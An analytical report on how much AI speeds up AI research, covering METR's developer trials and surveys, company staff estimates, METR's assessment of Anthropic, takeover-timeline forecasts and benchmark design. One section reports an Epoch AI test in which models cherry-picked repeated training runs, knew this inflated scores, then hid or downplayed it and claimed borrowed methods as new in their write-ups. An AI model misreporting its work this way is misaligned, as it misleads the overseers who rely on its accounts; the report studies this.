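Even people with nothing to gain from a claim can be wrong about how much AI helps them, because they don't see how the same work would have gone without it. A developer who finishes a task in an hour with AI has to guess whether it would otherwise have taken 50 minutes or three hours.

People's guesses about how much time AI saves them can easily be too high. Typing less may make the work feel faster, even when waiting for the AI, reading its output and fixing its mistakes use up the time saved. A task that AI finished in minutes is also easier to remember than several on which it wasted a little time.

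### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR checked such guesses against measured times in a randomised trial that ran from February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from code they already knew well. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. This stopped developers from keeping AI for the tasks that suited it best, which would have made it look more useful than it was. When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

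Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from early-2025 models and from developers who knew their code so well that an AI assistant had little to add. The developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because hardly anyone has checked self-reports this way. METR knows of no other study that used both a survey and a field experiment to measure the same thing in the same people.

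The developers believed their uplift was 1.25× when it was actually 0.84×, so they overstated it by about half. If people always overstated uplift by half, reported uplift would still grow at the same rate as actual uplift. One trial can't show whether the error stays the same as the tools improve.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results for more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

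METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

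An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 5%. If AI then improves until it saves 80% on those 30 tasks, the average saving rises to 27.5%, but the measured saving is still 5%.

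METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, so they found it hard to say how long either took.

The experiment still gives some information about where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that AI reduced the time taken by 6% overall but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers could apparently tell which tasks suited AI, even if they misjudged how much time it would save. The reanalysis put the time saving at 25% for the developer who gained most, well below some of the speedups that developers claim for themselves.

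METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw figures. A larger speedup is plausible because the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most. But METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup, and its belief in a larger one rests partly on conversations with participants, even though the experiment was designed to avoid relying on self-reports.

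### Speed, value and memory

Self-reports can mislead partly because people who are asked how much AI speeds up their work may report a large speedup even when it adds little value. METR gives the example of someone who uses AI to build a website for a research project that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If building the site fills a tenth of the working week, the person's speed uplift is 3.9× (0.9 + 30 × 0.1). But if the site hardly matters, the value of the week's work may barely have changed. Without AI, the person would never have built it.

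METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the value of their work as well as their speed. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4× to 2×, while the median reported speed gain was 3×. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower value estimates than any other group.

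METR looked into the highest answers, which came from seven people who had put their value gain at tenfold or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The survey also asked about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3× in March 2025, reported 2× for March 2026 and expected 2.5× for March 2027. Respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so an error in the recalled figure could make growth look either faster or slower than it was. The recalled 1.3× is close to the 1.25× that the trial's developers believed in at the time, when measured times showed a slowdown. If the survey's respondents were really at 0.84× in 2025 and are right about 2× now, their uplift has grown 2.4-fold in a year, rather than the 1.5-fold implied by their answers.

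Repeating the survey each year would help, but only if the same people answered. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains. If heavy users reported a 4× speedup and light users 1.5×, increasing heavy users from 30% to 70% of the sample would raise the average from 2.25× to 3.25× without anyone changing their answer. That rise would be real if the share of heavy users had grown in the same way across the whole workforce, but the survey alone can't show whether it has.

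Even when the same people respond, their answers can also change in meaning. People take on new kinds of work because AI makes it easy, which raises reported speed more than value. After a year of using AI daily, they may also only vaguely remember how fast they worked before. METR would like to ask the same people the same questions again, partly to see whether what they report in 2027 matches the 2.5× they expected for that year.

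### What staff at the AI companies say

The published staff surveys are small and hard to compare. According to METR's review of earlier surveys, Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people for its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and later polled 130 people on Slack for Mythos. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys counted all the time AI saved them, including on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

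METR says its median of 2× is consistent with the Opus 4.6 survey from early 2026. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were estimating their uplift at about 12×. These two figures don't establish that uplift grew sixfold in well under a year, because one comes from a survey of a handful of people and the other is an informal estimate.

Anthropic's formal statements sounded more measured. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research was in line with current trends. A steep trend would still mean very fast growth, so this doesn't contradict the company's warning in November that it might soon meet its threshold.

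Records of output avoid some of the problems with memory. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A change in who was measured therefore can't explain the rise, but the extra output may not have been equally valuable. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output rose eightfold, but every economic model Kwa (2026) applied to the figure gave an uplift per researcher above 2×. The calculation assumes that code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

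OpenAI surveyed 101 of its staff, according to The Rundown AI, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that means six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, the uplift is about 1.7×. The question was hypothetical, though, and respondents might answer differently if they actually had to lose colleagues.

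In October, the same people's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The contrast with 1.7× suggests many of those hours added little, or at least that running time is a poor guide to uplift. In interviews, staff complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. That may be a real change between the two models, though the evidence is a few people's recollections.

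In surveys of scientists elsewhere, the reported speedup depends partly on how the question is worded. Participants in an OpenAI pilot estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic researchers, more than 600 scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which is a speedup of about 1.2× on a 40-hour week. The two groups also used different tools and had different reasons to take part, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap, but the two numbers can't be used interchangeably in a trend.

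### From one person's uplift to faster progress

Uplift for a person, uplift for a team and faster improvement of the models are three different quantities, and the gain usually shrinks on the way from one to the next. If AI makes half of a researcher's work five times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67

Even if AI did its half instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast. The rest of this invented example follows the same gain through a company:

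| Quantity | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted half of one researcher's work | AI makes it five times as fast | 5× |
| That researcher's whole output | The other half is no faster | 1.67× |
| The team's output | Checking the extra work takes a tenth of everyone's time | 1.5× |
| Effective research effort | Computing for experiments is fixed, so effort rises with the square root of the team's output | 1.22× |
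| Pace of model improvement | Half of progress comes from research effort, and half from ever larger training runs that AI doesn't speed up | 1.11× |

A fivefold speedup that every researcher could honestly report ends up as an 11% faster pace.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the checking in the third row takes significant time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It wrote in September that overall progress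 would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

The assumption about computing is more open to dispute. In *Updates from METR report*, a forum post on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing. If so, the strictest views of the computing bottleneck are wrong, though Davidson thinks a shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson also points out that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort, so a faster pace doesn't confirm that staff were right about their uplift.

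In the same example, doubling the pace, as Anthropic's threshold requires, would take a tripling of research effort and a ninefold rise in the team's output. A true twelvefold uplift for whole teams would be more than enough. But if the staff had overstated their uplift by half, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true figure would be eightfold and the pace would rise 1.9-fold, just short of the threshold. Other assumptions would make the threshold much easier or harder to reach, so a staff estimate isn't enough to show whether a company has met it.

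### Extrapolating the reports

Forecasters use self-reported uplift anyway, because it bears directly on when AI could take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolate it along an exponential curve as one of several simple methods. The curve reaches a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

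Lifland and colleagues warn that the self-reports may be too high, which would make the date too early. They also say the date could be too late, because the method leaves out the extra speed that automated research would bring and because uplift could grow faster than exponentially. Their overall forecast is earlier, in 2027, and relies most on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Inflated self-reports distort a forecast more when the inflation starts partway through the data than when it is there from the beginning. Suppose staff report an AI speedup of 2× one year and 8× the next, and a forecaster expects full automation at 128×. The reported speedup is doubling every six months and has four doublings to go, so the forecaster predicts full automation in two years. If both reports were twice the true figure, the speedup really went from 1× to 4×. It still doubles every six months but has five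 doublings to go, which delays the date by six months. If only the later report was twice the true figure, the speedup really went from 2× to 4×. It doubles once a year and has five doublings to go, so full automation is five years away.

Doubting the self-reports can make a forecast earlier. Another of the project's methods relates uplift to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives a date of December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, but July 2027 if AI contributed little until a year ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within the past year.

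### What models say about their own work

Some AI companies now also use models to assess AI's contribution. Anthropic relies partly on Claude's ratings to estimate how much of the company's research Claude leads, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its logged data on delegated tasks. Using a model as a judge differs from asking it about its own work, but both methods depend on the model describing research accurately.

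Epoch AI tested this in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch AI cut both off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI.

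On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results, so chance made weak methods look stronger, much as it does when a company publishes only its best-scoring version. They recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote there that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in the write-ups it mentioned them only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both also described their methods at length as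 if they were new and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them.

A manager who read only the write-ups would have counted two successful inventions. People had to check the experiments to find out that this was wrong, and that checking offsets some of the time the models save. If newer models learn to write more convincing accounts of equally weak work, ratings based on those accounts will also rise even though the research has not improved.

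Epoch AI tested only one invention, so the percentages are a rough guide to what these models can do. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. GPT-6 Astra, which came out before they had finished, scored highest. But it had evidently already learned the human method and partly rebuilt it, which its write-up didn't mention either.

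## An estimate made with inside access at Anthropic

Epoch AI could correct the models' flattering write-ups because it also had their experiments. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR tried something similar with a whole company, comparing Anthropic's benchmark scores with internal records and staff accounts. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

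### What METR could see and publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so the scores were Anthropic's own.

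This was still far better evidence than Anthropic had offered earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey revealed little about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that might give earlier warning.

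Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers whether a finding depended on redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers speed up.

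Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

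### How METR got 1.9

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained in one year what would previously have taken nearly two.

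The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark questions is distributed. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption determines how much a gain near a benchmark's ceiling counts. If the questions' difficulties are spread evenly, a rise from 80% to 90% counts the same as one from 50% to 60%. On the standard S-curve it counts twice as much, so the same scores can show either a steady pace or a doubling.

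This is a growing problem for the AECI because its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Each benchmark also has more influence on the score than before, because there are fewer of them. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic as saying that it used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for previous launches.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

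When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

On the first reading, Anthropic's real acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Scores that were too low around October 2025 would make the earlier trend look too slow and the later one too fast. If two straight lines with the slopes given above met that month, understating the score there by only four points would turn a true acceleration of 1.4 into a measured 1.9.

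An error of four points is plausible. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Random errors in several models' scores would partly cancel out, but an error shared by all of Anthropic's models from that period would not, and METR's interval wouldn't account for it.

On the second reading, the 1.4 is misleading because rivals' benchmark scores exaggerate their abilities. That would make Anthropic's own trend the better guide to its progress. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, so that its own scores come out higher than Epoch AI's would. This would explain the acceleration only if the tuning had increased since October 2025, and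 nobody has published evidence of that.

The public index doesn't show the same speed-up. Its record score rose steadily, by about 15 points a year, from late 2024 to June 2026. Its one clear acceleration came in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline period, so METR was comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a period that was already fast for the industry. But METR notes that if Anthropic's own progress was relatively slow before late 2025, the later rise could look larger than it was.

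A similar series from another company could help show whether the change was specific to Anthropic. OpenAI included its own ECI series in its November post on research acceleration, as a measure of output alongside lines of code and number of experiments. The index is the most relevant of the three to METR's estimate, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without building better models. An analyst should calculate each company's change of pace separately before comparing them, since a point on one index may not equal a point on the other if the companies use different tests. Even a matching acceleration at OpenAI wouldn't be fully independent evidence, because both companies train for coding and other tasks that a program can mark.

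### A jump or a faster pace

Anthropic's public models alone are also consistent with a less dramatic explanation, that Mythos was a one-off jump and progress then continued at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Mythos Preview appears to belong to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Moving to a larger model can improve capabilities a lot, but the next model doesn't get the same gain again unless it is larger still.

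In this invented example, a company's index had been rising by 12 points a year before month 0:

| Month | Points gained with a 6-point jump in month 6 | Points gained if the pace doubles from month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 |

The totals are the same at month 6, and the 3-point difference at month 3 could easily be noise. The gap is much clearer by month 12, so if the company has a model at that point but hasn't released it, outsiders are missing the most useful observation.

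METR had observations of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that the acceleration was a one-off jump. METR likewise found that the models made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

The data on internal models don't rule out a combination of a jump and faster growth. When dprkay left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. That would mean about 25 points a year from now on instead of 29, which is still a large acceleration, but the difference would affect projections into 2027.

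The dates assigned to models also matter when a trend is this short. Brinsa explains that METR could date an unreleased model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Using such dates only for the newest models would exaggerate the recent pace of progress.

### From an index to AI's contribution

METR's conclusions go beyond the index, and the public evidence gets thinner with each step:

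| Claim | METR's estimate | What the public can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index rose faster | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The graph of AECI scores |
| Its models improved faster on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate | The AECI, and METR's account of evidence it couldn't publish |
| AI caused most of the current acceleration | About 80% | Some staff comments, and METR's account of evidence it couldn't publish |

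The second claim was the judgment of most, but not all, of the team, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that somebody can grade. Summaries can easily omit this restriction. Scripps News, for instance, introduced its story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

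Anthropic's private figures give this claim some support. In its public risk report for August, the company said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

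The third claim is the least certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

In the interviews that METR could describe, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions without help, but METR found that it could not yet do so in the most important parts of model training. In October, therefore, AI contributed mostly by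 making human researchers faster.

Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz accepts them as a condition of getting any assessment, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

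METR's reputation partly makes up for the missing evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking. METR also criticised the redactions, while noting that such criticism could make it lose future access to companies. But even a careful evaluator can misread evidence, and METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts would be most useful for interpreting this kind of evidence, but the redactions prevent them from seeing it.

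### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

METR's estimate is close to the doubling that the threshold requires, but it covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall capabilities. METR's baseline is also the average rate over a fixed period rather than the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that period, the relevant ratio would be lower. However, Anthropic only has to "expect" such a pace for the threshold to apply. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

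The policy requires only that the speed-up be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs, so AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. METR's 80% would meet that requirement if it is roughly right.

Cotra and Anthropic therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think the company is at or near the threshold, and an estimate that could be 1.3 or 3 can't show whether it crossed in August, crossed in November or hasn't crossed yet. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

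Cotra also estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. This is because AI hasn't sped up the growth of computing power for training or experiments.

Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the second figure to about ten because later discoveries take more work than earlier ones.

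This is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but it only weakly confirms that figure. METR treated the staff figure as very loose evidence, and Cotra's range would have fit any uplift from fourfold to well over tenfold.

### The forecasts built on the estimate

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source when it moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029.

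Lifland and colleagues first translate METR's result into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. One way to get this number is to raise 2 to the power 0.8, which assigns AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the total acceleration was 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it was 3-fold. The forecast's starting figure could therefore be much lower or higher and still be consistent with METR's result.

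The group's main model simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept those with an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and among these the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because AI's contribution tended to grow more slowly in the remaining futures.

Keeping only the futures with a 1.7 speed-up treats the speed-up as certain, but one this large was very unlikely under the model, with a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. With a prior that low, a noisy measurement should leave considerable doubt. Suppose an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up in 80% of cases where it was real and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the probability that it was real would rise only to 25%. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead, the probability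 would rise to about 63%.

Lifland and colleagues can reply that the 4% was the mistake. They are looking for what went wrong in their model, and Mowshowitz argues that forecasters who were surprised had ignored what the companies were telling them. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks earlier. That earlier estimate is a good reason to raise the 4%, although it comes from the same company and probably relies on much of the same data.

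The forecast also has some support that doesn't depend on AI's share of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues still get a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 if they extend the recent pace of progress with no further speed-up from automation. This holds only if the recent pace is real and continues, so whether it is a lasting 1.9 or a jump followed by 1.63 matters more here than the 80%.

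## What a better measurement of growth would require

To tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump, evaluators need time and a test that stays the same while the models change. They already have most of the necessary methods, though METR and Epoch AI each use only some.

### A design and the errors it deals with

Suppose a programme wants to know how fast AI models are improving at software engineering. Its design could have six parts:

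| Part of the design | Error it deals with |
|---|---|
| State the kind of work, the success rate and the scale before testing | Picking whichever measure shows the most striking change |
| Keep the tasks secret and replace some every year | Growth from leaked answers or practice on similar tasks |
| Rerun a panel of old models alongside the new ones | Changes in software or marking that look like progress |
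| Use one scaffold and report results at fixed inference budgets | Growth from extra spending or better surrounding software |
| Test the same models on both versions whenever the tasks change | A new scale that stretches or shrinks the growth rate |
| Have a second organisation measure growth with its own tasks | Errors that affect all of one organisation's results |

Test designers should choose the success rate before they build the test, because it determines how many tasks the test needs. A model that succeeds on 99% of a suite the size of METR's 228-task one would fail only about two tasks, too few to fit a reliable curve.

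Secrecy has to cover the topics of the tasks as well as the answers, for the reason given in *How to game the METR plot*. Esposito and Zhang recommend combining secret questions with open procedures. The programme would publish its methods, its experts' qualifications, its checks for leaks and how close the test is to saturation. In their model, a test's validity changes each year like this:

next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + renewal

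Here δ is the share of validity that the test loses each year as models improve and questions leak. If δ is 0.4, the programme has to replace 40% of the test's validity every year to keep it constant. The model assumes that open procedures lead to better renewal, so it explains why the arrangement might work but isn't evidence that it does.

Costa proposes using open-weight models for the panel of old models, because evaluators can keep their own copies. A company can withdraw a closed model or change it without telling anyone, and a changed model is useless as an anchor. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show that the statistical methods behind the ECI can help detect such changes. They studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. On several of these benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model under test could replace the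 full set, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. This would make regular reruns much cheaper, though the savings may not carry over to tasks that take an agent hours.

Because newer models make better use of large budgets, the programme should test every model at both a small and a large budget and publish both results. If an AI model does the marking, it has to stay fixed too. Costa cites research in which different AI judges gave the same answers different scores. Evaluators who need to change the judge can save the old answers and mark them all again.

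Changing the tasks requires enough shared models to anchor the scale, and Costa estimated that detecting a 10% stretch in it would take 23 to 31. The second organisation should test some of the same models as the first, using its own tasks and human timings. If one finds a doubling time of four months and the other finds six, at least one estimate has an error that its confidence interval may not include. Forecasters wouldn't know which is right, but they would know how much the answer depends on who measured it.

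### How long it takes to get an answer

Even a well-designed programme can't measure growth quickly. Suppose it tests one leading model at the start and another some months later, and that each time horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so each estimate has a standard error of 1/1.96, or about 0.51 doublings. If the errors are independent, the growth between the two models has a standard error of

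√(0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.72 doublings

The programme wants to know whether the horizon doubles every four months or every six:

| Time between tests | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months | Difference in standard errors | Chance of ruling out the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 doublings | 2 doublings | 1.4 | 28% |
| 18 months | 4.5 doublings | 3 doublings | 2.1 | 55% |
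| 24 months | 6 doublings | 4 doublings | 2.8 | 79% |

The last column assumes that one of the two rates is correct and uses the usual 5% significance level. After one year, the programme probably couldn't distinguish them, even though one means an eightfold rise and the other a fourfold rise, but after two years it probably could.

More precise estimates would shorten the wait. If the interval were a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, 12 months of measurements would be as informative as 24. Halving a random error usually takes about four times as many tasks, and they have to be long enough to challenge the newest models. METR got much tighter intervals for recent models when it roughly doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more. Testing both models on the same tasks also helps, because some errors in the human times cancel out. But estimates of a one-hour horizon and an eight-hour horizon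 depend on mostly different tasks, so the benefit may be small.

Acceleration is harder to confirm than growth. Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to three, and the programme tests one model a year before the change, another at the change and a third a year after it. The horizon grows by two doublings in the first year and four in the second. An error in the middle estimate pushes one year's growth up and the other's down, so the difference between the years has a standard error of about 1.25 doublings. The true difference is two doublings, or only 1.6 standard errors, so three tests of this quality couldn't reliably confirm a doubled pace, the change that Anthropic's threshold describes, even a year after it happened. Testing more models each year would help if their errors were independent.

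### The US government's evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has already used several parts of this design. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model matched US models released about two months earlier in the developer's figures, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A chart built from the developer's figures would therefore have shown about six months more progress than one built from CAISI's results.

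CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, which was a useful safeguard because a US agency has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. Two of the nine benchmarks weren't public. In one of them, PortBench, models have to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, but only 5 points below it on the public SWE-bench Verified. Preparation for the public test could explain the difference, but so could a real weakness at the kind of work in PortBench.

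CAISI uses item response theory to put models on one scale, as Epoch AI does, but applies it to individual questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes a fit to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. A 400-point rise in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving any question by ten. In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a question that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have about an 82% chance.

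CAISI also fixes the scaffold and the budget. It counts all output tokens, 23% of distinct input tokens and 2% of total input tokens, including text the model rereads at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 tokens of new material and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 492,000 weighted tokens, just within CAISI's limit of 500,000 for a task on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget. If the limit lowers newer models' scores more than older ones', CAISI's trend will understate the pace of progress.

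In May, CAISI also compared costs. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Repeating that comparison every year would show how much of the growth in scores came from higher spending.

CAISI's July chart puts a confidence band around the trend. Any straight line that leaves the band is statistically inconsistent with the data, so a reader can check whether a claimed steady rate fits. However, the trend starts with o1, so it can't show whether growth sped up in 2024. Some of the benchmarks are also saturated. All five models in the July results table scored at least 95% on all three maths tests.

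The programme's future is uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Measuring growth requires the same organisation to publish comparable results for years, and CAISI may not do so even though its methods are good.

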